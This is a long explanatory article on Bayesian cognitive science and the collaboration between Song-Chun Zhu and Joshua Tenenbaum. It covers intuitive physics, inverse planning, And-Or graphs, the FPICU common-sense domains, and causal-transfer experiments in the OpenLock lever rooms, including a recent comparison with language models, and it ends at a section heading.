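# Song-Chun Zhu, Joshua Tenenbaum and Bayesian cognitive science

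## What is Bayesian cognitive science, and what does it mean by an intuitive theory?

Song-Chun Zhu is a computer vision researcher who moved from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to Peking University in 2020 and heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). For years he has worked with Joshua Tenenbaum at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Hongjing Lu and Tao Gao at UCLA, all cognitive scientists who model the mind as Bayesian inference. Zhu states his views on AI partly in the terms of Bayesian cognitive science, both when he lists the common sense that machines lack and when he describes an agent by its architecture, capabilities and values (his CUV framework).

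Bayesian cognitive science tries to explain how people reach fairly confident conclusions from very little evidence. People can often see at a glance that a stack of plates will topple, and they can guess where a stranger is going after watching them cross a square for a few seconds. Visual evidence alone never settles such questions, because many different causes could have produced the same sight. Researchers in the field propose that people also draw on prior knowledge, and that they combine it with the evidence roughly as probability theory prescribes.

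### Bayes' rule and generative models

The prescription is Bayes' rule. In words: the probability of a hypothesis after an observation is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by how probable the observation would be if the hypothesis were true. In symbols, for a hypothesis *h* and data *d*:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

P(h) is the prior, P(d | h) is the likelihood and P(h | d) is the posterior. The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis under consideration and makes the posteriors add up to one. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, apply the rule to a collision between two objects. An observer can't see the objects' masses, but each hypothesis about the masses makes some rebounds likely and others unlikely, so the rebound is evidence about the masses.

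To get the likelihood, the observer needs a generative model, which describes how hidden causes produce observations. The observer can then use Bayes' rule to infer the causes from the observations. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) contrast generative models with discriminative models, which map data directly to labels. Both kinds of model can label a picture as a cat, but a generative model can also produce new pictures of cats, or answer questions it wasn't trained to answer.

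An intuitive theory is a generative model of some part of everyday life, such as objects or other people's minds. It is mostly unspoken, but its causal structure resembles that of a scientific theory, with entities and principles that relate them. Lake, Tenenbaum and their co-authors argue that two such theories belong to the "start-up software" of human development. Intuitive physics appears very early. Infants of two months, possibly younger, expect objects to persist, move along smooth paths and not pass through one another. Intuitive psychology also appears before speech. Infants expect agents to have goals and pursue them efficiently, and from about three months they begin to tell agents who hinder others from neutral ones.

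Lake and colleagues claim only that children have these abilities before they take on most other learning, and that the abilities make this later learning fast. They take no position on whether the abilities are innate or learned in the first months of life. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Yixin Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020), which Song-Chun Zhu and Tenenbaum co-wrote, also includes physics and the reading of intent among its five domains of common sense. The other three are functionality, causality and utility.

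### Intuitive physics: will the tower fall?

*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) presents the central model of intuitive physics. It proposes that people have in their minds something like a video game's physics engine, the software that moves objects forward in small time steps by approximate rules. Given a tower of blocks, the model works as follows.

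1. It samples a possible scene. An observer cannot tell exactly where each block sits, so the model shifts the blocks at random, typically by about a fifth of a block's shorter side. It also draws a small random push, about as strong as a light tap, to stand for a breeze or a vibration.
2. It simulates. An off-the-shelf physics engine applies gravity, friction and collisions to that version of the tower, step by step, and records where the blocks end up.
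3. It repeats this with fresh samples and pools the results. To answer "will it fall?", the model takes the average share of blocks that fell across all the runs.

The third step yields an expected proportion, which is not quite the probability that the tower falls but serves much the same purpose. A high proportion means that the tower collapses in most of the versions that fit what the observer saw. The same runs can also be used for other predictions, such as the direction of the fall, which the model calculates from the average final position of the fallen blocks.

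In the first experiment, 13 people rated 60 towers of ten blocks, six times each, on a scale from 1 to 7. The correlation between their average ratings and the model's output was 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When Battaglia and his co-authors removed the uncertainty, so that the model simulated each tower exactly as it stood, the correlation dropped to 0.64. People's answers matched the true outcome only 66% of the time, and the version with uncertainty captures many of their mistakes. One tower was delicately balanced but would have stayed up. Nearly all of the model's slightly shifted copies of it fell, and people rated it among the least stable.

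Four more experiments changed the question or the scene. In two of them, some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, and their colour showed which were which. In the last, people imagined a table covered with red and yellow blocks being bumped, and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would land on the floor. Each time, the researchers compared the full model with a version that lacked one relevant piece of knowledge.

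| Judgment | Full model | Reduced model | What the reduced model lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 | Uncertainty |
| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 | Uncertainty |
| Will it fall, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.80 | 0.63 | Mass |
| Which way, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.78 | 0.41 | Mass |
| Which colour falls off, bump from any side? | 0.89 | 0.68 | Obstacles on the table |
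| Which colour falls off, bump from a known side? | 0.86 | 0.64 | Obstacles on the table |

*Correlations with people's average judgments, from Battaglia and colleagues.*

The groups were small, ten people in several cases, but the pattern is consistent. A separate group that never saw how the towers really fell gave almost the same ratings, so practice in the laboratory does not explain it. Battaglia and colleagues estimate that a single judgment draws on only about three to seven simulations, based on how much each person's answers varied between repetitions. This small number makes the theory more believable, because people would not have time to run a thousand simulations for each judgment.

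A good fit does not prove that people simulate anything. Battaglia and colleagues tested a rival account, in which people judge from geometric features such as the tower's height, and it did worse than the simulation model in every experiment. Other rivals do better in simpler tasks. Smith and colleagues report that a weighted average of only 50 remembered collisions, with no model of physics, is enough to match people's judgments of which of two colliding objects is heavier. They doubt that memory could explain judgments about block towers, because blocks can be arranged in too many ways.

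Lake and colleagues describe an alternative to the simulation model, a neural network called PhysNet that Facebook researchers trained to predict the stability of towers of two to four blocks. It judged photographs of real towers as accurately as people did, but it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to learn this one task, and its confidence tracked people's confidence less closely than the simulation model's does.

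The argument has continued since. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) presents evidence that the mind has a special resource for physical judgments, but leaves open whether it works by simulation or by general rules. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* (2025) cites experiments in which people seem to map what they see to what they do quickly and rather inflexibly, and treats the extent of mental simulation as unsettled.

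### Intuitive psychology: inverse planning

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to oneself. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treat part of this ability, the reading of goals, in the same way as the towers. Here the generative model is a planner. It assumes that people who want something tend to take an efficient route to it, and the observer runs this assumption backwards, from the route to the goal:

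P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The first term on the right comes from a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a planning problem by its possible states, the actions available in each state and the cost of each action. In the experiments the world is a grid. A straight step has a cost of 1, a diagonal step has a cost of √2, and there are no further costs once the agent reaches its goal. The model allows for imperfect planning by giving lower-cost routes a higher probability, and a parameter, β, sets how strongly the agent prefers them. The agent almost always takes the shortest path when β is high, and wanders when it is low.

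In an invented example, a walker is either hungry and heading for a food truck, or thirsty and heading for a vending machine. Before the walker moves, the observer gives hunger a probability of 0.3 and thirst 0.7. The walker then takes a path that has a probability of 0.9 if the goal is the food truck and 0.2 if it is the vending machine.

- Food truck: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
- Vending machine: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
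- Posterior for the food truck: 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

The observer first thought the vending machine was more than twice as likely as the truck, but now favours the truck by almost two to one. The path was a strange way to get to the machine, though it did not rule the machine out.

Baker and his co-authors tested the idea with animated mazes. In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot, which the instructions described as an intelligent alien, move across a grid with three possible goals marked A, B and C. The animation stopped partway and people rated how likely each goal was. A wall stood in the way, sometimes solid and sometimes with a gap that made B easy to reach. When the alien walked around the wall instead of through the gap, people lowered their estimate for B, so they were taking into account a route the alien had not taken.

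The researchers compared several priors over goals. The model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.82 when each agent had one fixed goal and 0.97 when the goal could occasionally change. A much cruder heuristic, that the agent wants whatever it has just moved towards, reached 0.96, so on most trials the planning model did little better. The two differed where the last few steps were ambiguous but the whole path was not. At those points, both people and the planning model rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, while the heuristic rated them about equal.

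In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The changing-goal model reached 0.95 and the heuristic 0.91. In the third experiment, 23 people saw an agent make the same detour from several starting points and then predicted its route from a new one. A model that allowed for a subgoal, an intermediate stop on the way to the final goal, reached 0.96. The changing-goal model and an extended version of the heuristic each reached only 0.54.

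Lake and colleagues add an argument for planning models, one that does not depend on mazes. Suppose one agent is walking towards a box and a second agent blocks the way. A simple cue, that blocking is hostile, gives the natural interpretation. But if the box holds something harmful and the first agent does not know it, the second agent is helping. If the first agent knows and wants the box anyway, the second is being paternalistic. The cue needs another exception for each variation, while a model with beliefs and desires only needs different values for them. The 2009 model could not handle this scenario, because it assumes that the agent sees the whole environment and so has no separate representation of a false belief. Baker and colleagues only sketch how to add one.

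### And-Or graphs and probabilistic programs

Zhu came to generative models from vision, and he writes them down differently. Zhu and Mumford's *A Stochastic Grammar of Images* (2007) sets out the And-Or graph, a probabilistic grammar for pictures. An And-node splits a thing into its parts. An Or-node is a switch between alternatives, each with a probability. Links between the parts specify how they must fit together.

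One example is their diagram for a clock, which the University of British Columbia (2007) reproduced in a set of slides. The top node is an And-node, because a clock consists of hands, a frame and numbers. "Hands" is an Or-node whose options include two hands and three hands, and "numbers" is an Or-node whose options are Arabic numerals, Roman numerals and none. These five options alone give six kinds of clock. A hinge relation joins the hands at the centre and a radial relation lines up the numerals.

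Setting every switch yields a parse graph, which describes one particular clock. To interpret a picture, the program looks for the parse graph that is most probable given the image. This is Bayes' rule again, with parse graphs as the hypotheses. Because a grammar can recombine parts from its training examples, Zhu and Mumford report that about 20 to 50 distinct examples per category were usually enough.

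Tenenbaum's group favours probabilistic programs, which are computer programs that include random choices. Such a program serves as a generative model because each run produces one possible outcome. *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, by Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, gives the example of a function that picks a person's eye colour at random one time in ten and otherwise calls itself to look up the eye colour of one of the person's parents.

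### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

Critics object that modellers can adjust the hypotheses and priors until the model matches people's behaviour, so the match is weak evidence about the mind. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, argue that much of the research tries to explain behaviour "from rational principles alone" and leaves out the psychological and neural processes that produce it. They compare the research in this respect with behaviourism.

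In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues reply that nobody holds the view that Jones and Love attack. They say that Bayesian researchers care a good deal about algorithms and mental representations, and that they rigorously compare several models, within and across papers. If that is right, a prior chosen to make a model look good should eventually be replaced by a better one.

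The objection applies to the block-tower and maze experiments to different degrees. Battaglia and his co-authors fitted the uncertainty about block positions once, in the first experiment, and used the same value in the later ones. For the bumped table, they changed only what the new task required, mainly the force of the push. A model with conveniently chosen settings would probably have failed in at least one of these experiments.

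The maze results are more open to criticism because the best settings changed between experiments. The best value of β was 2.0 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5.0 in the third. The prior over goals that worked best also changed, from goals that switch to goals with a stop on the way. Baker and his co-authors guarded against overfitting by testing each model on data held out from the fitting, and they found that a fairly wide range of settings worked almost as well. But they could not say which kind of goal people would have in mind in a new task. They call this a puzzle and suggest that a hierarchical model, which would infer the kind of goal together with the goal itself, may solve it.

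## What have Zhu and Tenenbaum published together, and how did the collaboration arise?

Zhu came to the study of common sense through computer vision. He started from the theory of David Marr, a neuroscientist who defined vision as finding out what is where. In Marr's account, as Zhu and colleagues summarise it, the visual system first builds a sketch of simple features, then works out surfaces and depth, and ends with a full three-dimensional scene. Zhu did his doctorate with the mathematician David Mumford, and their 2007 image grammar continued this effort to recover a scene from an image.

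From about 2010 Zhu turned to what he calls the "dark matter" of vision, the things that pixels do not show and a viewer has to infer. He compares them to the unseen matter that astronomers assume in order to explain how the universe moves. In a picture of a kitchen, for example, a viewer infers what the kettle is for and that the person holding it wants tea. Psychologists had studied such inferences for decades, which gave Zhu a reason to work with them.

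Much of the money came from MURI, a US defence programme that funds research across several disciplines and universities. Zhu led two successive MURI projects, with MIT and Yale among the partners. Workshops linked to the projects took place at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and CogSci, the annual conference of the Cognitive Science Society.

Researchers also moved between the groups. Tenenbaum's page in dblp, an online computer science bibliography, lists papers with Tao Gao from 2012. They wrote about how people and machines judge where someone is looking, and by 2020 Gao was at UCLA. Yibiao Zhao and Tianmin Shu went the other way, from doctorates with Zhu at UCLA to work with Tenenbaum at MIT. Shu has published more than a dozen papers with Tenenbaum since 2020, including one on AGENT, a benchmark for psychological reasoning.

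### Three joint works

The dblp list of Tenenbaum's publications contains only three works he wrote with Zhu: a robotics paper from 2016, *Dark, Beyond Deep* from 2020, and a machine learning paper that appeared as a preprint in 2022 and at the ICML conference in 2023. A later version of the list, which runs into 2026, adds no others. That version includes 492 conference papers by Tenenbaum, so he has rarely written with Zhu.

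Three may be a slight undercount, because dblp covers computer science much better than psychology and leaves out both the 2009 maze paper and the 2013 block-tower paper. But it is unlikely to have missed many joint papers. Zhu and Tenenbaum seem to have shared grants, ideas and younger colleagues far more often than they published together.

Zhu and Tenenbaum combine their methods most directly in *Inferring Human Intent from Video by Sampling Hierarchical Plans* (Holtzen, Zhao, Gao, Tenenbaum and Zhu, 2016). The paper presents a way for a robot to work out what a person is trying to do from incomplete observations. The intent is hierarchical, with smaller goals inside larger ones, as when someone fills a kettle to make tea.

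Yan and Ding outline the method in student slides of the same title. The program defines a posterior distribution over plans, as in inverse planning, but represents the plans with an And-Or graph. It infers the person's intent and the state of the scene together. As the video goes on, it keeps only the most likely explanations, so it doesn't have to search every possible plan.

According to the slides, the method assumes that people plan optimally and know everything about the scene, so it has the same trouble with false beliefs as the 2009 maze model. Holtzen and colleagues report that, in experiments in a 3D environment, the inferred intents matched human judgment well and also helped with tracking objects and recognising actions. The help with tracking and recognition matters more for computer vision, because it shows that a guess about someone's goal can help a program identify what is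 visible.

### Small data for big tasks

*Dark, Beyond Deep* is much broader. It has twelve authors, eleven from UCLA and Tenenbaum from MIT. They argue that computer vision had settled into "big data for small tasks", in which researchers use a huge set of labelled images to train a classifier for one narrow job. They want the reverse, "small data for big tasks", in which a single system has enough common sense to handle many tasks after little training.

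One of their examples is a picture of a kettle, a ketchup bottle and a dog. A viewer can tell that water is about to come out of the kettle, and that somebody put the ketchup bottle upside down so that gravity would bring the sauce to the opening. The dog seems to have nothing under it, so there must be a glass table, although the glass is very hard to see.

Zhu and colleagues use "dark" as a measure of how much common sense a viewer needs beyond what an object looks like, so even a visible object can be partly dark. Recognizing a face takes little common sense, but recognizing a chair takes more, because chairs vary so much in shape that they have mainly their use in common. The water inside a closed kettle is near the dark end of the scale.

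The authors sort this knowledge into five domains, with the initials FPICU.

| Domain | What a viewer has to work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | What people can do with an object or a place | A mug offers one grip on its body and another on its handle |
| Physics | What supports what, and what could fall | A dog in mid-air must be standing on something |
| Intent | What someone is trying to do | A hungry person is walking to a food truck |
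| Causality | Which actions change the state of things | Flipping a switch turns on a light |
| Utility | What someone prefers, judging by their choices | A person accepts some costs and avoids others |

*The five domains, with examples adapted from Zhu and colleagues.*

They expect this kind of knowledge to carry over to new scenes, because a cup works the same way in every kitchen, and to reduce the number of examples a system needs. They also expect it to let a system reason in both directions, from pixels up to an interpretation and from general knowledge back down to the pixels.

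### Why causality comes first

The authors treat causality as the foundation of the other four domains. Understanding someone's intent requires asking what caused their behaviour, and using a tool requires foreseeing the effects of using it. They treat intuitive physics as causal understanding applied to objects.

Part of their case comes from perception. In the 1940s the psychologist Albert Michotte studied displays in which one ball moves up to another and stops, and the second immediately moves off. People see the first ball launch the second, even when they know that both are only patches of colour on a screen. A short pause between the two movements destroys the impression. In later experiments, people who had watched many launches became less likely to see a launch, but only when the new display fell on the same part of the retina. Vision scientists take such location-specific adaptation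 as a sign of early visual processing, so people may see some causes much as they see colour.

People also consider what could have happened instead. In another experiment, participants judged whether one billiard ball had caused another to go through a gate or had prevented it from doing so. Their eye movements suggested that they simulated where the second ball would have gone without the first. The more certain they were that the outcome would have been different, the stronger their causal judgments.

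Zhu's contribution here is a program he wrote with Amy Fire to learn causes from ordinary video. It works on fluents, which are states that can change, such as whether a door is open or a screen is on. The program repeats the following steps.

1. It compares its current causal model with the statistics of the video, such as how often a light comes on just after someone touches a switch.
2. It looks for the causal relation whose addition would yield the largest gain in information.
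3. It adds this relation, adjusts the model to fit the observed statistics, and starts again.

The result is a causal And-Or graph, whose Or-nodes list the different ways a change can come about. For example, a screen may go dark because someone switched it off, or because nobody touched the computer and the screensaver started. In scenes of people opening doors, refilling water and working at computers, the highest-scoring relations consistently matched those that human observers considered causal, and the low-scoring relations matched those they did not.

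This agreement does not show that the program found the true causes. Two events can occur together because a third causes both, and watching alone may never reveal the third. Zhu and colleagues accept this limit because they aim to match everyday human judgment, which is also less strict than a controlled experiment. They prefer their approach to the causal networks statisticians use, because the number of possible networks grows so fast with the number of variables that the method has mostly worked with only a handful. They suggest that a learner should consider only relations that seem reasonable, accept that it may be wrong, and keep testing its model by acting.

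The claim that people perceive causes has more support than the claim that causality is the foundation of the other domains. The authors present the foundation claim as their opinion, and their examples show that the other domains involve causes, but not that a system must learn about causality first. The block-tower model has no separate causal component. Its physics engine already computes what would happen if a block were heavier or a push came from the left, so the causal knowledge is part of the physics.

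### Finding a food truck from footprints

In work published in 2018, Xie and colleagues applied the programme to intent. They used video of people crossing an outdoor area, filmed from a distance. The picture is so poor, and the view so often blocked, that a program can hardly recognise the objects people are walking towards, but their paths are much easier to see.

The model treats a useful object, such as a food truck, vending machine or bin, as the source of an attractive field, similar to gravity. Other things repel people, such as a bad smell or grass they would rather not step on. A person with a given intention responds to the relevant fields and takes the path that minimises a quantity called the action, which adds up energy over time. Physicists use the same principle to derive the motion of a ball or a planet.

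The program then works backwards from the paths. If many paths from different starting points bend towards the same spot, something there probably attracts people, and the pattern of visits is a clue to what it is. Zhu and colleagues say this kind of reasoning can also be used to predict where a person will go next.

The method is closely related to inverse planning. But Baker and colleagues told their observers the possible goals, whereas Xie and colleagues had to discover them by pooling many people's paths. Their method needs a busy place, because a single person's path would reveal little. It could also misidentify a spot as a goal when people pass through it only because the architecture funnels them there, unless the model already includes the positions of the walls.

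### Who contributed what

Tenenbaum's influence on *Dark, Beyond Deep* is clearest in the passages on intuitive physics and on inferring people's goals. The paper's account of intuitive physics relies on the block-tower model and on later experiments in which people made quantitative judgments about liquids and sand that simple rules of thumb could not explain. The paper also cites brain imaging which suggests that some parietal and frontal regions are much more active during physical judgments than during similar judgments about other things. These regions also help with planning actions and using tools. The paper's account of intent starts from inverse planning.

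The And-Or graphs, the fields of attraction and most of the systems that interpret rooms come from Zhu's side. One of these systems simulates how people would walk through a room and calculates which objects they might knock over. A cup at the edge of a table or next to a walkway is at greater risk than one in the middle. The program also assumes that people arrange their rooms so that things do not fall, and it rejects any interpretation in which furniture would float or topple.

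The two groups use physics for different purposes. Tenenbaum's model succeeds when it makes the same mistakes as people, while Zhu's systems succeed when they recover the real layout of the room, so reproducing a human illusion would not help them. Both can start from the same assumption about stability, but doing well on one test is only weak evidence of doing well on the other.

The 2020 paper is a review that brings together models and experiments, many of them the authors' own, to illustrate what the approach could do. The authors did not build one system with all five kinds of common sense and compare it with a data-driven rival on the same tasks. There is evidence for the parts, some of it good, but the claim that together they would give a machine humanlike common sense remains a proposal.

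### Rules, similarity and a problem with dogs

The third joint work is narrower and does report a new experiment. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Generalization*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2022) ask how people and machines extend a concept to new cases. One way is to apply a rule, such as that a canteen is a room with serving windows, tables and chairs. The other is to judge by similarity, such as calling an animal a dog because it looks like dogs seen before. Tenenbaum published a paper on rules and similarity in concept learning in 1999, and Bayesian models had since covered both in one framework, though mostly for small artificial problems. Shi, Xu and colleagues try to do the same for photographs.

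Its hypothesis is that the best method depends on how complex a concept looks. A ball is so simple that one example or one attribute is enough. A canteen takes a list of attributes, and a dog would need such a long list that people rely on overall appearance instead. The length of a useful description should therefore rise and then fall as visual complexity increases.

To test this, the authors need to know which attributes best describe a concept. They define the representativeness of an attribute *z* for a concept *c* as

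RoA(z, c) = log [ P(z | c) / Σ P(ĉ) × P(z | ĉ) ]

where the sum runs over all the other concepts ĉ. The score is high when the attribute is common in *c* and rare elsewhere. Take an invented world with zebras, tigers and horses, whose prior probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Stripes are visible on 90% of zebras, 80% of tigers and 2% of horses, while all three animals have four legs.

- Stripes: log [0.9 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.02)] = log (0.9 / 0.25) ≈ 1.28
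- Four legs: log [1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1)] = log (1 / 0.8) ≈ 0.22

Every zebra has four legs, but stripes are much more representative of zebras. The model estimates whether a few new pictures show a certain concept by adding up the evidence from all the attributes, with more weight on the representative ones.

The researchers trained neural networks to classify the images in six datasets and used the networks' internal features as attributes, rather than writing attributes by hand. They ranked the attributes for each concept, then gave the network the highest-ranked one, the top two, and so on, until it could tell the concept from the others. A concept's "subjective complexity" is the number of attributes the network needed. Visual complexity is the entropy of the images, a measure of how unpredictable they are.

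| Dataset, from least to most visually complex | Content | Subjective complexity (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| LEGO | Toy bricks | 0.10 |
| 2D-Geo | Flat geometric shapes | 2.91 |
| ACRE | Objects that combine simple attributes | 3.08 |
| AwA | Animals | 5.08 |
| Places | Scenes | 2.74 |
| ImageNet | Many kinds of object and animal | 1.28 |

*Results from Shi and colleagues.*

If these are natural logarithms, the networks needed about one attribute for a LEGO concept, 160 for an animal in AwA and three or four for a concept in ImageNet. A test of the shape split the data at a turning point and fitted a straight line to each side. The slope was 1.10 before the turning point and −2.57 after it, and both were statistically significant.

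Each of the six networks came close to its full accuracy with less than a fifth of its attributes, and five did better with under 5% than with all of them.

The values still rise and then fall when the animals are left out. But there are only six datasets, and they differ in more than visual complexity. For example, they have different numbers of concepts, and a network may need more attributes to separate fifty similar animals than to separate a beach from a kitchen. The confidence interval for Places is also wide, from 1.63 to 4.72.

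The peak is also awkward for the hypothesis. The paper's example of a concept too complex to describe is a dog, yet the animal dataset has the longest descriptions. The experiment also measures neural networks, whose features need not be the ones a person would name, although earlier psychological research had found an inverted U in people, which makes the result more plausible.

In a second part of the study, Shi and colleagues tested the two kinds of generalisation directly. They tested rules with analogies, such as what relates to a watermelon as a banana relates to a cucumber, and similarity with comparisons, such as whether a dog is more like a cat or a bicycle. Networks with longer descriptions did better on the analogies and worse on the comparisons, as the hypothesis predicts.

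### Has the 2020 diagnosis held up?

Half of the diagnosis in *Dark, Beyond Deep* is out of date. The paper describes a field in which each system did one narrow job. A single large model can now write programs, answer questions about photographs and plan a journey, so big data turned out to be compatible with big tasks. The paper's discussion of causality directly compares people and machines in an experiment with rooms full of levers. The machines were reinforcement learning agents that had to learn the task by trial and error, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that has already learned from a large part of the internet.

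The other half, about small data, is harder to judge because "little training data" can mean few examples of a new task or little experience overall. A large model often needs only a few examples of a new task, or none, but it has already been trained on an enormous amount of text and images. People also bring a great deal of preparation from evolution and infancy, although a child hears and reads far fewer words than a large model is trained on. Large models have therefore made a lot of progress towards adapting quickly, but they are not an attempt to learn common sense from as little experience as a child has.

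Zhu and Tenenbaum's later paper departs from the position of *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020). In it, Shi and colleagues write that human priors alone are insufficient for the natural visual world and often brittle. They expect large collections of images and text to supply human-level priors, and their experiment takes its attributes from networks trained in the way that *Dark, Beyond Deep* criticised. The Bayesian part of the theory remains, but some of what modellers used to specify by hand now comes from data.

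Tenenbaum's recent publications go further in this direction. A 2023 paper uses language models to supply the prior over goals in a Bayesian theory of mind, and a 2025 paper adds language to such a theory to interpret what people say about beliefs. His group also still works on measuring common sense. The 2025 entries in dblp include a framework for testing what language models know about the world, a study of how far extra training can improve the visual cognition of models that combine images and text, and a proposal to assess machines with games they have never seen. Unfamiliar games are a sensible choice because a model that has read about well-known psychology experiments could pass the standard tests from memory.

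## What did Zhu's experiments with Hongjing Lu and Tao Gao find?

Zhu's papers with Tenenbaum contain little new data on people. He has run more experiments with Hongjing Lu and Tao Gao, on causes, physical and social events, shared beliefs and a user's priorities. These topics cover much of the FPICU list. The work on causes has had the most follow-up.

### Escaping from a room of levers

In *Human Causal Transfer* (2018), Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues, including Lu and Zhu, asked whether people who work out how to open one set of locks can use what they learned on another set that looks different. Their task, OpenLock, is a virtual escape room with a robot arm, seven levers and a locked door. Three or four of the levers are grey and control the lock. The rest are white and never move, but players have to discover this.

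Each attempt allows three moves, two on the levers and one on the door, and then the room resets. Players have 30 attempts to find every combination that opens the door. A single combination is only a chain of events, so players have to find the full set to show that they understand the structure behind it. There are two possible structures:

- **Common cause:** one particular lever has to come first. It releases all the other grey levers, and any one of those then unlocks the door.
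- **Common effect:** any of several levers can come first. Each of them releases the same last lever, which unlocks the door.

The study had 240 students in six groups of 40. Two groups went straight to rooms with four grey levers and solved five in a row. The other four groups practised in six rooms with three grey levers, all with the same structure, and then faced one four-lever room. The structure stayed the same for half of them and changed for the other half.

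Practising on the same causal structure as the test room helped. In the common-cause room, people who had practised on common cause needed fewer attempts than people who had practised on common effect (p = 0.01). In the common-effect room, the reverse was true (p < 0.001). The levers had moved between rooms, so nobody could succeed by repeating memorised moves.

Zhu and colleagues report in *Dark, Beyond Deep* that practice helped in the larger rooms, even when it was with the wrong structure. Some of the benefit must therefore come from general familiarity with the game, such as knowing that white levers never move. The better evidence for abstract causal knowledge is the difference between the groups that practised with the right structure and those that practised with the wrong one.

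In the four-lever rooms, the common-effect structure was harder than the common-cause structure. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that the feedback explains the difference. In a common-cause room, a wrong first lever doesn't move, so the player knows at once that the attempt has failed. In a common-effect room, a player can choose a correct first lever and still go wrong on the next one.

The researchers gave the same task to a reinforcement learning agent, which learned from rewards using DDQN, an algorithm that had done well on Atari games. The agent had much easier conditions than people did, with 300 attempts per room and 100 passes through the practice rooms. Still, its share of failed attempts rose when it trained on a series of four-lever rooms.

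After practice on smaller rooms, about 30% of the agent's attempts in the common-cause room were solutions, whichever structure it had practised on. In the common-effect room, the figure was 42% after practice on the same structure and 16% after practice on the other. This looks like slight transfer, though far less consistent than in people.

The comparison between DDQN and the students is not quite fair. DDQN was built to learn one game at a time and had no memory of which solutions it had already found. The students also already had years of experience with doors and locks.

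### Learning about levers and about structure

Edmonds, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Theory-based Causal Transfer*, again with Lu and Zhu, built an agent that keeps two kinds of knowledge apart.

1. At the level of individual levers, it counts which colours, positions and actions have gone together with something moving. A long-term count carries over from room to room. Each new room starts with a scaled copy that changes faster, so the agent can adapt to the room it is in.
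2. At the abstract level, it assigns probabilities to three structures: a simple chain, common cause and common effect. After each room it updates them according to how closely each structure resembles the solutions it found. In a new room it lists every way the levers could fit a structure, and crosses out those that a failed move has ruled out.

It then multiplies the two to score each possible step:

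P(step | evidence) ∝ P(effect | colour, position, action) × P(step | structure, moves and solutions so far)

In an invented example, a room has three grey levers, A, B and C, and the agent has just found that A then B opens the door. If the structure is common cause, A must come first, and the other solution is A then C. If it is common effect, B must come last, and the other solution is C then B. If earlier rooms have left the agent with a probability of 0.8 for common cause and 0.2 for common effect, and the lever counts support A and C equally, it starts its next attempt with A, which it favours over C by four to one.

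The agent played under the same rules as people, with 30 attempts and one visit to each room. Like people, it had more difficulty with the common-effect structure than with common cause. It also did better in the common-effect room after practising on that structure (p = 0.004). In the common-cause room, however, the structure it had practised on made no significant difference, whereas it did for people.

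Edmonds and colleagues also tested six reinforcement learning algorithms, which had 700 attempts per room and 200 passes through the rooms. Three learned to solve four-lever rooms from scratch. Only one, A2C, benefited from earlier practice, and only in the common-cause room. In every other case, the algorithm did worse after practice than when it started from scratch.

However, the Bayesian agent had a large head start. Its designers gave it the ideas of a common cause and a common effect, so it only had to find out which one applied. It also assumed that the room was deterministic, and it listed every hypothesis in advance, which would quickly become impractical in a larger problem. The experiment shows how useful such ideas are to a learner that already has them, but leaves open how a person or a machine might acquire them.

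### Have language models closed the gap?

Zhu's group in Beijing returned to the task without Lu or Tao Gao. In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested four AI models from late 2025 on four-lever rooms and compared them with the students from 2018. For the transfer test, they gave each model a written list of the three solutions to an earlier room with the same structure.

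| | Attempts without earlier knowledge | Attempts with earlier knowledge | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | 19.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 | 17.9% (not significant) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | 10.5% (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | −10.5% (not significant) |

*Average attempts to find all solutions, with the models working from text, from Xiang and colleagues.*

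Three of the models beat untrained people when they worked from text, and Gemini with no earlier knowledge beat trained people. The old finding that machines can barely solve these rooms therefore no longer holds. Some models did worse with images than with text. Given only images, GPT-5.2 solved 39% of common-cause rooms and 10% of common-effect rooms, compared with 100% and 67% from text. Gemini solved every room in every format.

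Xiang and colleagues report that the models lacked immediate transfer. Trained people found their first solution after about 5 attempts instead of 9, while no model improved significantly on its first solution. Gemini did improve on its second, from 3.3 attempts to 1.1. The researchers conclude that the models have to explore a new room before they can use what they have learned, and that they differ qualitatively from people.

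That conclusion seems too strong. Knowing the structure helps little before the first solution, because the player still doesn't know which lever has which role. It helps most afterwards, as in the example with A, B and C, and Gemini became almost perfect at that stage. People may have found their first solution faster mainly because they had learned to ignore white levers in six practice rooms. The models had no practice rooms. The sample solution in the paper names levers by position, and the colours could change between rooms.

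Xiang and colleagues also criticize the models because each did better on one structure than the other, which they say people did not. But the 2018 experiment found that people had more trouble with common effect, both in the last of the five baseline rooms and in the transfer test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, so the measured gaps may be out of date.

### From pouring liquids to moving dots

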